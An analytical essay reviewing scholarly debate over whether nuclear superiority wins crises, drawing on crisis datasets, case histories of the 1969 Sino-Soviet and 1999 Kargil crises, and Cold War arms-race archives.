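### Why a large lead may look useless

In *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, Fanlo and Sukin (2023) used data from the International Crisis Behavior project and found that the superior state was more likely to win when the two arsenals were of similar size. As the gap widened, this association weakened, and in very unequal crises superiority brought no advantage. They explain this mainly by selection, arguing that a vastly inferior state will usually give in before a crisis starts because a nuclear war might annihilate it. Such a state resists only if backing down would also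 threaten its existence, and it is then willing to run enormous risks.

Their result is a serious problem for the claim that a larger lead produces more victories in crises, but less of a problem for the idea that superiority gives a state leverage. If their explanation is right, a state with a large lead wins many disputes that never become crises, as in the example above. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023), which presents the finding to a policy audience, raises the possibility that superiority is a disadvantage for the United States. That would be true only if the crises the United States loses matter more than the concessions it gets without a crisis, and the crisis data do not include those concessions.

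A nuclear revolution theorist could explain the unequal crises more simply, by saying that extra warheads are useless against a rival that can retaliate. But this doesn't explain the superior state's advantage when the arsenals are similar in size. Kroenig's theory doesn't easily explain it either, at least for large arsenals. A state with 11,000 warheads facing one with 10,000 would probably suffer almost as much in a war as its opponent, so it is odd that superiority helps most in contests like this. Conventional strength or chance may be responsible.

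Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that selection effects have misled both sides of the debate. They reason that if a state can avoid a crisis by conceding early, the crises that still occur will be mostly between well-matched opponents, and the outcome will depend on what they do during the crisis rather than on their arsenals or commitments. This agrees with Powell's auction model, in which a crisis occurs only when the balance of resolve is unclear. It might also explain why shows of force were the only consistent predictor in Sechser and Fuhrmann's study. Downes and Glaser make an exception for surprise threats, since the target has had no chance to stay out of the crisis.

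### What a warhead count leaves out

All these comparisons need a measure of the nuclear balance, and most use the number of warheads. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, objects that governments also consider the type, quality and arrangement of forces, and often have poor information about their rivals. Logan repeated two prominent statistical studies with other measures of the balance and found that their results changed. Researchers who agree on who won each crisis must therefore still choose which kind of superiority to test.

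Scholars disagree about the nuclear balance even in the Cuban missile crisis, the crisis they have studied most. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union in October 1962, but the political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald concluded that it had no military incentive to use nuclear weapons first. *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis* (2019) argues that they were wrong, and that scholars should examine both what each side's forces could do and what American officials believed.

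### What 26 pairs can support

With so few cases, even a large advantage would be difficult to detect. Suppose the superior side has a 70% chance of winning any crisis that has a winner. In a sample of 12 such crises, it would have to win at least ten for a simple coin-toss test to show a statistically significant advantage, which would happen only about a quarter of the time. Even then, researchers would overestimate the advantage, since ten wins out of 12 is 83%. A significant result from Kroenig's data could therefore be exaggerated, and an insignificant one is poor evidence that superiority has no effect.

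Nuclear superiority does not guarantee success in a crisis, because the side with more warheads failed to win about half the time. Still, inferior states appear to have done worse, since the superior side has more wins both on the original list and after the changes that Higgins and colleagues proposed. That lead could come from nuclear weapons, conventional forces or the choice of which disputes to pursue, and 26 pairs are too few to separate these explanations.

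## Case histories of nuclear threats

Letters, transcripts and memoirs can sometimes show whether anyone involved in a crisis considered the nuclear balance, which a tally of crisis outcomes cannot. In the roundtable by Goldgeier and colleagues, Pegahi explains that if Kroenig is right, leaders of the superior state should cite their advantage in warheads or expected casualties to explain why they pressed hard, and leaders of the inferior state should cite their disadvantage to explain why they gave way.

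Kroenig set himself an easier test by searching the record for "superiority talk". He wrote that it would have hurt his theory more if nobody had raised the subject at all. In the Stimson Center report, Christopher Preble and Lucas Ruiz reply that neither talk about the nuclear balance nor silence about it shows whether it mattered. They are right, but if silence is not evidence, it is hard for any document to prove that superiority was irrelevant. The best evidence would be a private statement, made at the time of the decision, in which a leader gave the balance as a reason.

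### How the surveys choose their cases

Scholars of nuclear threats have mostly studied different events. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft of their article on nuclear compellence, Downes and Glaser define a threat strictly, counting one only if a nuclear-armed state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened, in words or by moving its forces, to use a nuclear weapon if the target refused.

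| Survey | Cases | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Betts (1987) | The more serious Cold War confrontations | Leaders were mostly very reluctant to run nuclear risks |
| Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) | 19 possible attempts at nuclear coercion | Nuclear threats hardly ever work |
| Kroenig (2018) | Cuba 1962, the Sino-Soviet border 1969, the Middle East 1973, Kargil 1999 | The superior side got its way each time |
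| Downes and Glaser (2024 draft) | Ten nuclear threats in nine cases | Three threats succeeded |
| Stimson Center (2026) | Kroenig's four crises again | Superiority frightened rivals but did not compel them |

Glaser points out that Betts left out five of the superpower crises in Kroenig's statistics, including the Congo rescue of 1964 and Angola in 1975. Glaser thinks nuclear war was too unlikely in these crises to influence anyone. Most of the remaining superpower crises, such as Berlin and Cuba, came before both sides clearly had secure second-strike forces. If Glaser is right, the Cold War offers almost no serious crisis for testing whether a difference in expected damage matters when both states could devastate each other, which is what the two theories disagree about.

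Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear threats are not believable as tools of coercion, because carrying them out would do too much harm to the state making the demand, whose survival is rarely at stake. Downes and Glaser find that only about six of Sechser and Fuhrmann's 19 cases involved a nuclear threat meant to compel. Sechser and Fuhrmann allow that two of these, Cuba and the Sino-Soviet crisis, may have been successes, though they call the Sino-Soviet one "feeble". Two exceptions among six threats are a much bigger problem for their theory than two among 50 would be.

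Kroenig wrote case studies only of crises that he thinks the superior side won. In his own data, the inferior side won the Berlin Wall and Angolan crises, and a close study of either might have shown why superiority failed to bring victory. His four cases can't show that superiority usually works, though they can illustrate how it might.

Preble and Ruiz re-examine the same four crises, so they inherit this selection. They also ask only whether superiority helped with compellence, so they miss part of Kroenig's argument about 1973. Late in that year's Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its nuclear forces on alert, and Kroenig credits the American lead in warheads, nearly two to one, with deterring the Soviet Union from intervening. Preble and Ruiz answer that Washington extracted no concessions from Moscow, but successful deterrence doesn't require any. Their better objection is that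 Moscow was never going to risk a direct fight with the United States over Egypt and Syria.

They also reject testing theories on crises, because each crisis happened once, under conditions that will not recur. Yet they generalise from four cases when they conclude that history "consistently" shows superiority to be useless.

### Ten threats and two routes

Downes and Glaser list these threats:

| Date | Threat | Demand | Route | Success |
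|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States to Japan | Surrender | Surprise | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union to Britain and France | Withdraw from the Suez Canal area | Surprise | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union to the United States, Britain and France | Withdraw from West Berlin | Selection | No |
| 1961 | The same | The same | Selection | No |
| 1962 | United States to Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Both | Yes |
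| June 1969 | Soviet Union to China | Resume border talks | Selection | No |
| August 1969 | The same | The same | Selection | Yes |
| October 1969 | United States to Soviet Union and North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Selection | No |
| 1973 | United States to Egypt | Drop a request for American and Soviet troops | Surprise | No |
| 2001–02 | India to Pakistan | Stop supporting terrorism and hand over 20 suspects | Selection | No |

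The 30% success rate comes from the draft. Downes and Glaser published a later version in *Security Studies* in June 2026. Its abstract describes the same two routes but gives no totals, so the final count may differ.

According to the selection argument, the target can see a nuclear threat coming and could have conceded earlier, so the two sides still in the crisis are usually well matched. Because both have already taken the nuclear balance into account, the outcome depends on signals sent during the crisis. In the Berlin crises, for example, Nikita Khrushchev kept extending his deadlines and then cancelled them, and Western governments concluded that he would not act.

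On the surprise route, the target enters the dispute not expecting a nuclear threat, or thinking one very unlikely. When the threat comes, the target must add the nuclear balance to its calculations, so a threatener with a large advantage should be more likely to succeed. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example, because its leaders did not know that the atomic bomb existed. Historians still argue about whether the bombs or the Soviet invasion of Manchuria did more to cause Japan's surrender.

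Counting Cuba as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats succeeded, compared with one of the other six. This is very thin support for the theory, because three successes distributed at random among the ten threats would put at least two in the surprise group a third of the time. Japan and Egypt also had no nuclear weapons, which leaves Suez and Cuba as the only surprise threats to nuclear-armed states. Suez fits the theory in one respect. The Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on Britain and France, but it could not yet carry them out, and British leaders were not very worried. They called off their attack on Egypt mainly because of American economic pressure.

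The surveys all treat the Cuban missile crisis as important but classify its outcome differently. Kroenig counts it as an American victory that superiority made possible, while Preble and Ruiz count it as a compromise. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that American coercion worked but say it "was not necessarily a slam dunk". Downes and Glaser think both sides compelled concessions, since Khrushchev removed his missiles while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Their table lists the American threat as the raised alert level of US forces on 24 October, but by their account news of the alert reached Moscow too late to affect Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. Khrushchev feared that an invasion of Cuba would turn into a nuclear war. Cuba would be a doubtful success if only explicitly nuclear signals counted.

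The count also depends on which cases Downes and Glaser exclude. Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state later claimed that nuclear threats had made China accept an armistice in Korea in 1953. Downes and Glaser exclude this case because none of the supposed threats stands up to scrutiny. Counting it as a success would raise the total to four out of 11.

A harder problem is that a state might give way before anyone threatens it. Downes and Glaser doubt that this has happened. They argue that a target would expect nuclear threats only over very important issues, where historians would notice a concession. They also argue that the target would do better to wait, since the threat might never come. Their argument is reasonable for nuclear threats as they define them, but less convincing for superiority in general, because a government that quietly avoids a quarrel with a stronger rival leaves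 historians little evidence.

### The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969

In 1969, the Soviet Union threatened China, which it believed it could disarm. China had tested its first nuclear weapon only five years earlier. On 2 March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 men. Mao Zedong apparently meant the ambush as a warning after earlier Soviet provocations, and he told his forces to stop after a second battle on 15 March. Downes and Glaser think he probably did not consider Soviet nuclear weapons at all, because he thought the border too minor to start a serious crisis.

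Soviet leaders feared a much larger attack in a region where China had about twice as many divisions. They threatened nuclear retaliation to deter one and repeatedly asked for talks about the border. When China ignored them, they turned to compellence. In June, they moved nuclear-capable bombers to the Far East, where the crews practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities. Even so, Mao rejected another Soviet offer of high-level talks in July.

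In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. Boris Davydov, a KGB officer at the embassy in Washington, put the question to a State Department analyst over lunch on 18 August. On 27 August, CIA director Richard Helms told reporters about these approaches. The same day, the Chinese leadership ordered preparations to evacuate people and industry from the big cities and told residents to dig shelters. The next day, it mobilised the border provinces. Mao remarked that a single atomic bomb could kill all the top leaders if they stayed together in Beijing.

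The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met his Chinese counterpart, Zhou Enlai, at Beijing airport on 11 September. Zhou told him that China would treat an attack on its nuclear facilities as war and would fight to the end. Sechser and Fuhrmann date China's agreement to negotiate to this meeting, but in a letter a week later Zhou still described border negotiations as yet to be arranged. China tested two nuclear devices in late September. On 7 October, it agreed to talks and dropped its condition that Moscow first admit that the border rested on "unequal treaties".

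Chinese leaders were still afraid, and suspected that the plane bringing the Soviet negotiators might be carrying nuclear weapons. Mao and other leaders left the capital in mid-October, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. The talks opened on 20 October and continued for years, and the two countries settled the border only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

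Kroenig calls the Soviet nuclear threats against China a rare case of successful nuclear compellence. Preble and Ruiz reply that the Soviet Union gained no territory and did not punish China for starting the fighting. Downes and Glaser answer more convincingly that Moscow had demanded only that China negotiate, and China did. The threats therefore succeeded, though the concession was small. Moscow made no nuclear threats during the talks, so China's stubbornness there is not evidence that such threats fail.

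Hyun-Binn Cho offers a competing explanation for China's change of mind, arguing that Romanian diplomats had passed on Richard Nixon's interest in better relations and that Beijing thought talks with Moscow would help bring them about. Downes and Glaser object that Cho has no direct evidence from Mao or his inner circle, and that the Chinese notes of the key meeting with the Romanians do not mention Nixon's message. Cho also accepts that the August threat had an immediate effect. Fear of attack therefore seems the stronger explanation, though China may have had both reasons.

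It is harder to say how much the nuclear balance contributed to that fear. The Soviet Union was as superior in March and June as in August, yet for months this achieved nothing. Downes and Glaser conclude that what changed was China's view of how much Moscow cared. Rachel Whitlark, another member of the roundtable, likewise credits the credibility of the threat rather than China's inferiority. But Soviet superiority may still have been necessary, even though it stayed constant. Soviet leaders thought they could destroy China's small arsenal in a first strike, and it is hard to imagine them asking foreign governments about an attack on a country that could certainly have destroyed Moscow in return.

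The signalling explanation also has a weakness. Practice bombing runs seem like a strong signal, and the main reason to call them weak is that they failed. However, China's later emergency measures independently show that the August signal frightened its leaders.

Soviet superiority had limits too. Nikolai Ogarkov, later chief of the Soviet General Staff, argued that a few nuclear weapons would "hardly annihilate" a country of China's size, which would fight on relentlessly. China's huge army thus provided some of the deterrence that a second-strike force would have. The crisis is good evidence that a state with a disarming first-strike advantage can frighten a rival into a modest concession. But both theories accept that such an advantage matters, so the crisis does little to settle whether a smaller one would.

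### The Kargil conflict of 1999

Kroenig's other Asian case began in the spring of 1999, when Pakistani forces crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied positions on the Indian side near Kargil. India drove them back with what Kroenig calls a major military operation, and Pakistan withdrew. India probably had enough fissile material to build more warheads than Pakistan could, so Kroenig counts this as a case in which the superior state showed greater resolve and won. He cites later statements by India's defence minister, George Fernandes, and its national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra.

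Pegahi thinks the conflict contradicts the theory from start to finish. The inferior side started it, and the Pakistani generals who planned the operation do not seem to have thought much about nuclear weapons. They did not want to withdraw even after India counterattacked, because they expected to hold out until winter froze the front in place. The prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, whom the generals had told little about the operation, flew to Washington to seek a face-saving way out. Pegahi attributes Sharif's decision to concerns other than nuclear weapons, including fear for his own safety.

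India's behaviour was also less bold than Kroenig suggests. Its leaders forbade the armed forces to cross the Line of Control, although the air force could have struck Pakistani supply lines and depots on the other side. They also did not open a second front. In 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons, India had responded to a similar Pakistani operation by crossing the ceasefire line and opening a second front.

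This comparison suggests that nuclear weapons made India more cautious, which Kroenig need not deny. His claim is that an India with more warheads than Pakistan will be bolder than an India with fewer, and a comparison with 1965, when neither country had nuclear weapons, can't test that. Pegahi's better evidence is the memoir of V. P. Malik, India's army chief, who attended almost every key meeting. Malik supposed that ministers must have had the nuclear factor in mind, but wrote that it was "never mentioned or discussed". If ministers did not discuss nuclear weapons, they are unlikely to have compared the two countries' expected losses.

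Preble and Ruiz add that neither government reliably knew which had the larger or better arsenal. They also accuse Kroenig of a double standard. He discounts American officials who later denied that superiority had mattered in the Cuban crisis, saying they had political motives, but trusts the recollections of Fernandes and Mishra. Historians can check the Americans' accounts against thousands of pages of records from the time, while many of the Indian and Pakistani files are still secret. By the same standard, Malik's memoir is not conclusive either. Still, India's conventional success and the diplomatic pressure on Pakistan explain the withdrawal well enough without the nuclear balance.

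Later crises between India and Pakistan give Kroenig's theory little support. South Asian Voices' *The Start of a New Race for Nuclear Superiority?* extends the test to nine crises from 1998 to 2016, using estimates of how many weapons each side could have made. By those estimates, India led until mid-2007 and won two of its four crises in that period. Pakistan then moved ahead, but most of the later crises ended in stalemate or compromise. The outcomes are disputed, as are the sizes of the arsenals. For example, India says it launched a successful cross-border raid after an attack on its base at Uri in 2016, but Pakistan denies that the raid took place.

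### Why the balance may matter in some crises only

If leaders worried about a nuclear attack in 1969 and barely discussed nuclear weapons in 1999, there may be no single rule for all nuclear crises. Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort them by two questions. One is whether either side sees a large advantage in using nuclear weapons first, for example because it might destroy the other's arsenal or lose its own. The other is whether leaders can control escalation, which depends on things like firm command over the weapons, clear red lines and good communication. This gives four types of crisis:

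| | Leaders can control escalation | Leaders may lose control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little reason to use nuclear weapons first** | "Stability-instability": the conventional balance matters most (India and China at Doklam, 2017) | "Brinkmanship": resolve matters most (Cuba, 1962) |
| **Strong reason to use them first** | "Staircase": the conventional and nuclear balances both matter, depending on how far the crisis escalates (Kargil, 1999) | "Firestorm": the nuclear balance matters most (a possible US–North Korean crisis) |

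On this view, nuclear revolution theory describes brinkmanship crises well, and nuclear superiority is most valuable in firestorm crises. Leaders are expected to enter stability-instability crises more readily because these carry the least nuclear risk. Datasets will therefore contain many crises in which nobody had reason to think about the nuclear balance, which could hide the balance's effect in other crises.

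The scheme explains why researchers with different lists reach different conclusions, but classifying a crisis still requires judgement. Critics who think the United States did have a military reason to strike first in 1962 would classify the Cuban crisis as a firestorm rather than brinkmanship, and superiority matters more in a firestorm. Kargil is also hard to classify, given Malik's account of the meetings. The Sino-Soviet crisis seems closest to a firestorm, since one side believed it could disarm the other and the weaker side put a rudimentary force on alert.

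*Threading the Needle* suggests another reading of India's restraint at Kargil, in which staying behind the Line of Control helped India win rather than showing weak resolve. Keeping a conventional campaign limited reduces the danger of accidents and shows the rival that its survival is not at stake. Pakistan was losing the conventional contest, but it had no large nuclear advantage that would have made a last-resort threat to escalate believable.

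The Soviet Union had a large nuclear lead over China in 1969. It feared that China's more numerous troops would overwhelm its own, and it made its most explicit nuclear threats only after fighting, diplomacy and milder threats had failed to get China to negotiate. This resembles the article's account of superiority as a last resort for a conventionally weak state. The fit is imperfect because the Soviet Union had better-equipped troops and feared a conventional defeat rather than already suffering one. But the account would explain why Moscow's nuclear lead had some effect in the autumn after having none in the spring. That delay is harder to explain with Kroenig's theory, in which superiority emboldens a state from the beginning.

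## What American and Soviet leaders believed about the strategic balance

Nuclear crises were rare, but the superpowers bought nuclear weapons every year of the Cold War, and officials had to explain what the weapons were for. Their purchases and explanations show how much governments valued a nuclear advantage when they were not under the pressure of a crisis.

The arms race is hard to reconcile with nuclear revolution theory because it continued after each superpower could destroy the other. The United States bought weapons accurate enough to destroy hardened Soviet missile silos and occasionally tried to build defences for its population. Green describes how American planners also prepared for a long nuclear war, with command systems and sensors that could direct follow-up strikes during the fighting. The Soviet Union also kept building weapons and overtook the United States in long-range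 missiles.

### Forces that were equal and looked equal

American policy in the 1970s was essential equivalence, meaning that American nuclear forces should be, and be seen to be, no weaker overall than Soviet ones. The policy grew out of a dispute over the first arms control agreements. The Interim Agreement of May 1972 froze the number of missile launchers for five years and left the Soviet Union with more. The Nixon administration thought that American leads in multiple warheads, bombers and technology made up for this. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, replied that nobody could freeze technology and that it "cannot substitute for numbers" in a permanent treaty. According to an account in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration accepted the principle of equal numbers only after Jackson dropped another proposal, which threatened to end the agreement if Moscow pursued a huge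 build-up.

Through Jackson's amendment, the U.S. Congress (1972) asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. In the same resolution, Congress endorsed a Soviet-American declaration that "efforts to obtain unilateral advantage" were inconsistent with avoiding nuclear war. Both governments could accept this declaration while disagreeing about who had the advantage.

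James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, wanted Americans, Soviet leaders and third countries to see American and Soviet strategic forces as equivalent. This was hard to achieve because the forces were so different, with the United States ahead in heavy bombers and the Soviet Union in heavy missiles. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, admitted in a September 1974 statement to the Senate, now in the Ford Presidential Library, that equivalence "involves subjective judgment". Negotiators had to decide whether to insist on equality in every category or let a lead in one make up for a deficit in another.

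A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that decision. Country A has more warheads, country B has more launchers, and neither will accept a deficit in either category. A builds 700 new missiles with three warheads each, and B then fits more warheads to its existing missiles:

| | A's launchers | A's warheads | B's launchers | B's warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,700 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
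| After A matches B's launchers | 2,400 | 8,100 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
| After B matches A's warheads | 2,400 | 8,100 | 2,400 | 8,100 |

Countries A and B nearly doubled their combined warheads, from 8,500 to 16,200, although neither tried to get ahead. If they had let A's lead in warheads offset B's lead in launchers, they could have kept their original forces. An arms race is therefore poor evidence that either side wants superiority, since a strict demand for equality can lead to the same purchases.

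In November 1974, Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok to an equal ceiling of 2,400 on each side's strategic weapons. This gave Jackson equal numbers, but he thought the ceiling was too high, and NZPA-Reuter reported in December that he was leading the critics of this agreement as well.

### Kissinger's question and Nitze's answer

At the Moscow summit in the summer of 1974, Kissinger asked reporters "what in the name of God is strategic superiority?" and what anyone could do with it "at these levels of numbers". In her column *strategic superiority*, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly answered that clear American superiority had protected the United States and its allies all over the world from 1945 to 1968. But the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons for the first four of those years and few that could reach America for some time afterwards, whereas Kissinger was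 asking about two countries that each had enough to destroy the other.

In his Senate statement, Kissinger sounded much like a nuclear revolution theorist. He said the United States would probably come out of an unrestrained arms race ahead in most categories, but the benefit "would remain elusive". Neither side would passively let the balance shift very far, so each round of competition would probably restore it at a higher level. Yet he also warned that the appearance of inferiority, "whatever its actual significance", could have serious political consequences.

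These two views are hard to reconcile. If looking inferior would weaken Washington against Moscow, then looking superior would strengthen Moscow, but Kissinger had just suggested that a lead was of little use to anyone. The views are consistent only if the harm of looking inferior comes from a source other than Moscow, such as nervous allies, or if no lead lasts long enough to exploit. Kissinger later wrote that his question in Moscow had reflected fatigue and exasperation rather than analysis.

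Paul Nitze, who served administrations of both parties for four decades, thought nuclear superiority was obviously useful. In a 1956 article he compared nuclear weapons to the queens in chess, which may never take a piece but still affect which smaller pieces can safely advance. After resigning from the American arms control delegation in 1974, he warned that the Soviet Union was trying to become able to win a nuclear war.

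Nitze and other critics of arms control warned that the Soviet Union might destroy most of America's silo-based missiles using only part of its own missile force. The president would still have submarines, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy the remaining Soviet silos. Firing them at Soviet cities would lead the Soviets to destroy American cities. Nitze called this "suicidal" in a passage that Jasen Castillo quotes in a 2021 *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on Green's book. A president who foresaw this might back down in a crisis before anyone fired. Nitze wanted the United States to have enough counterforce to convince Moscow that it could not count on winning.

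The argument is coherent, but it requires extraordinarily bold Soviet leaders, who would have to trust that the Americans would not launch their missiles on warning and that a president would reason calmly after an attack on American soil. Castillo notes that Cold War studies of limited nuclear attacks still estimated tens of millions of casualties on each side. The fear also rested on American intelligence estimates that greatly overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles in the 1970s, as Pavel Podvig found in 2008 from the papers of a Soviet defence official. Avey, who cites Podvig's work, observes that whenever a gap or window of vulnerability did open, it seemed to favour the United States.

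### When a useless lead could still matter

Kissinger's worry about appearances became the main defence of essential equivalence. According to this perceptions argument, a lead with no military value could still have political effects if rivals, allies or a country's own leaders thought it mattered. Kissinger reasoned that the psychological impact of nuclear weapons could be crucial because nobody had experience of fighting with them and probably nobody would use them.

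Jervis's own theory gives this argument some support. William d'Ambruoso's *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution!* attributes to Jervis the view that beliefs shape reality more in the nuclear age than they did before. Officials only imagine nuclear wars, so no battle corrects a mistaken view of who is stronger. When the two sides are about equally vulnerable, much of the remaining competition is also over ideas and symbols.

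A mistaken belief could also decide a crisis, because leaders who overestimate their ability to limit damage will take larger risks than the facts justify. In his reply to the roundtable's reviewers, Green calls this perverse because the side that correctly believes in stalemate has reason to back down while the mistaken side holds firm. Governments therefore have an incentive to monitor their rivals' beliefs and try to change them, often through their own nuclear doctrine.

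Jervis replied that governments create these perceptions themselves by talking as though the numbers mattered. An official who warns that the country is falling dangerously behind also encourages allies and rivals to treat missile counts as a measure of power. If the official explained instead that enough forces would survive an attack whatever the other side built, a deficit would mean much less. In 1974, Kissinger told the Senate that by most reasonable measurements the United States had held an important advantage in 1972 and still did. Americans who nevertheless complained of inferiority may have done more to create an impression of weakness than Soviet missiles did.

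This reply is persuasive about the American debate, but reassurance is easier for the country that is ahead. A country that is behind has every reason to say that numbers don't matter, whether or not it believes so, and listeners may discount what it says. Talk may also fail to calm an ally. Early in Jimmy Carter's presidency, American officials decided that the Soviet SS-20, a new missile aimed at Europe, posed no special threat because NATO had other weapons to counter it. West Germany and other allies were not reassured, and they convinced Washington that it needed to respond urgently. They worried about whether America would defend Europe rather than about the total number of warheads, but their anxiety did not begin with American alarm.

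The evidence that perceived parity emboldened Moscow is thin. *The New Balance in Asia*, a chapter in *Three and a Half Powers*, attributes a sudden but brief burst of Soviet assertiveness in 1968 mainly to parity with the United States. It adds that Soviet officers began to talk as if a conventional war in Europe were realistic, because each side would deter the other from using nuclear weapons. But it also credits parity with making Moscow more interested in arms talks, which began in November 1969. If parity can explain both assertiveness and negotiation, it is a weak explanation for either. The chapter is also a Western interpretation of Soviet behaviour, made without access to the Politburo's discussions.

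### What the archives show

Declassified records give a better picture of American beliefs. Green studied documents from the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations and found that leaders never fully accepted that the stalemate was permanent. They worried that changes in technology might make submarines, silos, bombers or their command systems vulnerable. Small improvements could matter a great deal. The most important American gains in counterforce in this period came from gradual refinements to existing designs, which made missiles more accurate and submarines quieter.

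American leaders also doubted that Soviet leaders believed in mutual assured destruction. The Soviet Union had built deep shelters for thousands of party officials, and its military doctrine and exercises seemed to be based on the idea that a nuclear war could be won or at least survived. In a 1975 estimate, American intelligence agencies wrote that the Soviets probably expected civil defence to "preserve a political and economic cadre" and help the country survive as a nation. This is good evidence of what Americans feared but much weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders thought, because a government can build bunkers for its officials and still regard nuclear war as a catastrophe.

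Carter is the crucial case for Green's argument. He took office wanting to rely less on nuclear weapons, but his administration ended up competing in nuclear arms so that Moscow would not conclude it was ahead. This supports the perceptions argument better than the case for superiority, because the administration was not trying to exploit an American advantage.

Soviet records suggest a different anxiety. Green and Austin Long, in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), argue that Soviet leaders made great efforts to protect their second-strike force but were unsure they could keep it secure indefinitely. They had reason to worry, because the United States was much better at tracking Soviet submarines off American coasts than the public knew. The Soviet navy moved many of its missile submarines to protected waters near home, though Green adds that some older ones never stopped patrolling near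 the United States.

If Green and Long are right, both governments doubted that mutual vulnerability was secure. This weakens the claim that stalemate is obvious and easy to keep. It does less damage to the rest of nuclear revolution theory, according to which a government should buy whatever it needs to be able to retaliate. Protecting submarines and hardening silos fit that advice. The American hunt for Soviet submarines is harder to explain, since it makes sense only if Washington thought it might find enough of them to matter.

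Lieber and Press argue more broadly in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* that to deter an attack reliably, a state needs an arsenal that no conceivable first strike could destroy, which is a hard standard to meet. A small, vulnerable arsenal deters well in peacetime but becomes a prime target once war begins. In their view, the small Soviet force of the 1950s made American aggression less likely but vastly increased the damage the Soviet Union would have suffered in a war. States that understand this have reason to keep improving their forces and to worry about a rival's improvements.

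### Replies from defenders of the nuclear revolution

Avey grants much of this but thinks uncertainty also restrains governments. In a crisis, a state that doubts its forces would survive may put them on alert or disperse them, which raises the chance of an accident or a false alarm. Leaders who see this danger become more reluctant to fight. Green objects that if leaders might lose control in a crisis, it is unclear why the same weakness would not threaten deterrence in peacetime. Avey answers that the danger varies, rising sharply as war approaches and leaders learn what their own military procedures involve. He calls the argument preliminary. It could help explain why nuclear powers rarely fight, but not which side will give way, since both become more cautious.

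Avey also doubts that American behaviour can be generalised to other countries. Britain and France have kept much smaller forces, closer to what nuclear revolution theory recommends. The United States has the most secure homeland of any nuclear power, at least against conventional attack, yet it has competed harder than almost any other, probably because of its alliances. Green and Kroenig both think these alliances make American strategy depend on superiority. If so, the American build-up shows how hard it is to protect distant allies, and a country without such commitments might have little use for the same weapons.

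According to d'Ambruoso, leaders don't have to believe in deterrence for it to work. He counts each government that planned to fight and win a nuclear war, but then avoided one, as a hard case that supports the theory. He also points out that the United States kept for thirty years to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences, so it did not have to compete in every area. These points are a useful reminder that governments can plan for a war without deciding to fight it. But they support the claim that nuclear weapons prevent war, which Kroenig mostly accepts, rather than the claim that superiority is useless in a crisis.

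He argues that no crisis has run out of control because everyone fears one will. That may be true, but a few decades of good luck would also explain why none has.

### Who wanted the weapons

Defenders of nuclear revolution theory have long blamed the arms race on military services, arms companies and hawkish politicians. If they are right, the weapons the two countries built are very weak evidence of what their leaders believed.

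Scott Sagan, another reviewer in the roundtable on Green's book, shows how far military planners could depart from policy. In 1974, a presidential directive required them to prepare options that would spare major Soviet cities, in the hope that Moscow would spare American ones. In the 1980s, General Lee Butler and Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, discovered that the planners had defined "city" so narrowly that an attack meant to spare the cities would have obliterated them all, and that they had not told the White House. A historian who read only the directive would wrongly think that the United States had a carefully limited war plan.

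Green accepts the example but draws the opposite lesson. The military was attached to a single, all-or-nothing plan of attack, much as the theory of assured destruction would predict, while civilian leaders wanted more ways to fight. Organisational interests therefore held back competition in this case. Green also found little evidence that arms manufacturers had shaped the preferences of the White House and Congress. His evidence makes it difficult to dismiss the whole competition as something officers and contractors forced on unwilling presidents. It is less complete for the 1960s, when Defence Secretary Robert McNamara gave up some competitive programmes, a decision Green concedes his theory only partly explains.

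Sagan also objects that Jervis, Waltz and Glaser were telling governments what to do, so American policy can't refute them. Green replies that such advice also implies predictions. If it is correct, no sensible alternative exists, and governments that ignore it must have irrational or parochial motives. He thinks he has found a sensible alternative and shown that leaders followed it.

### What the competition can prove

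Leaders who chose to compete for strategic reasons may still have doubted that superiority worked. Castillo recalls Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, winning over an audience in Chicago by asking supporters of the nuclear revolution what would happen if they were wrong about the power of assured destruction. Suppose a weapons programme costs 10, and a leader sees a 5% chance that it will prevent a loss of 400. Its expected benefit is 20, so the leader should buy it despite being 95% sure that it is useless. Much of the spending in the 1970s could have been this kind of insurance.

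The arms race therefore offers little help in choosing between the two theories. Suppose the superpowers had a 90% chance of competing if superiority gave real leverage, and an 80% chance if it didn't, since fear, habit, alliances and domestic pressure could still have led them to compete. Someone who began with even odds and then learned that they had competed should raise the probability of real leverage only from 50% to about 53%. Private documents in which leaders expected to gain bargaining power would be stronger evidence of their beliefs, but the leaders could still have been wrong.

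Green argues that peacetime competition reassured allies, drew Soviet resources into areas where Moscow was less efficient and put political pressure on the Soviet leadership. He thinks technical advances affected Moscow more than did elaborate doctrines for fighting a nuclear war, which had little connection with what the weapons could do. One visible effect on Moscow was that it moved its submarines towards home waters. Sagan notes that this also gave Washington more warning of an attack, and so may have made both sides safer.

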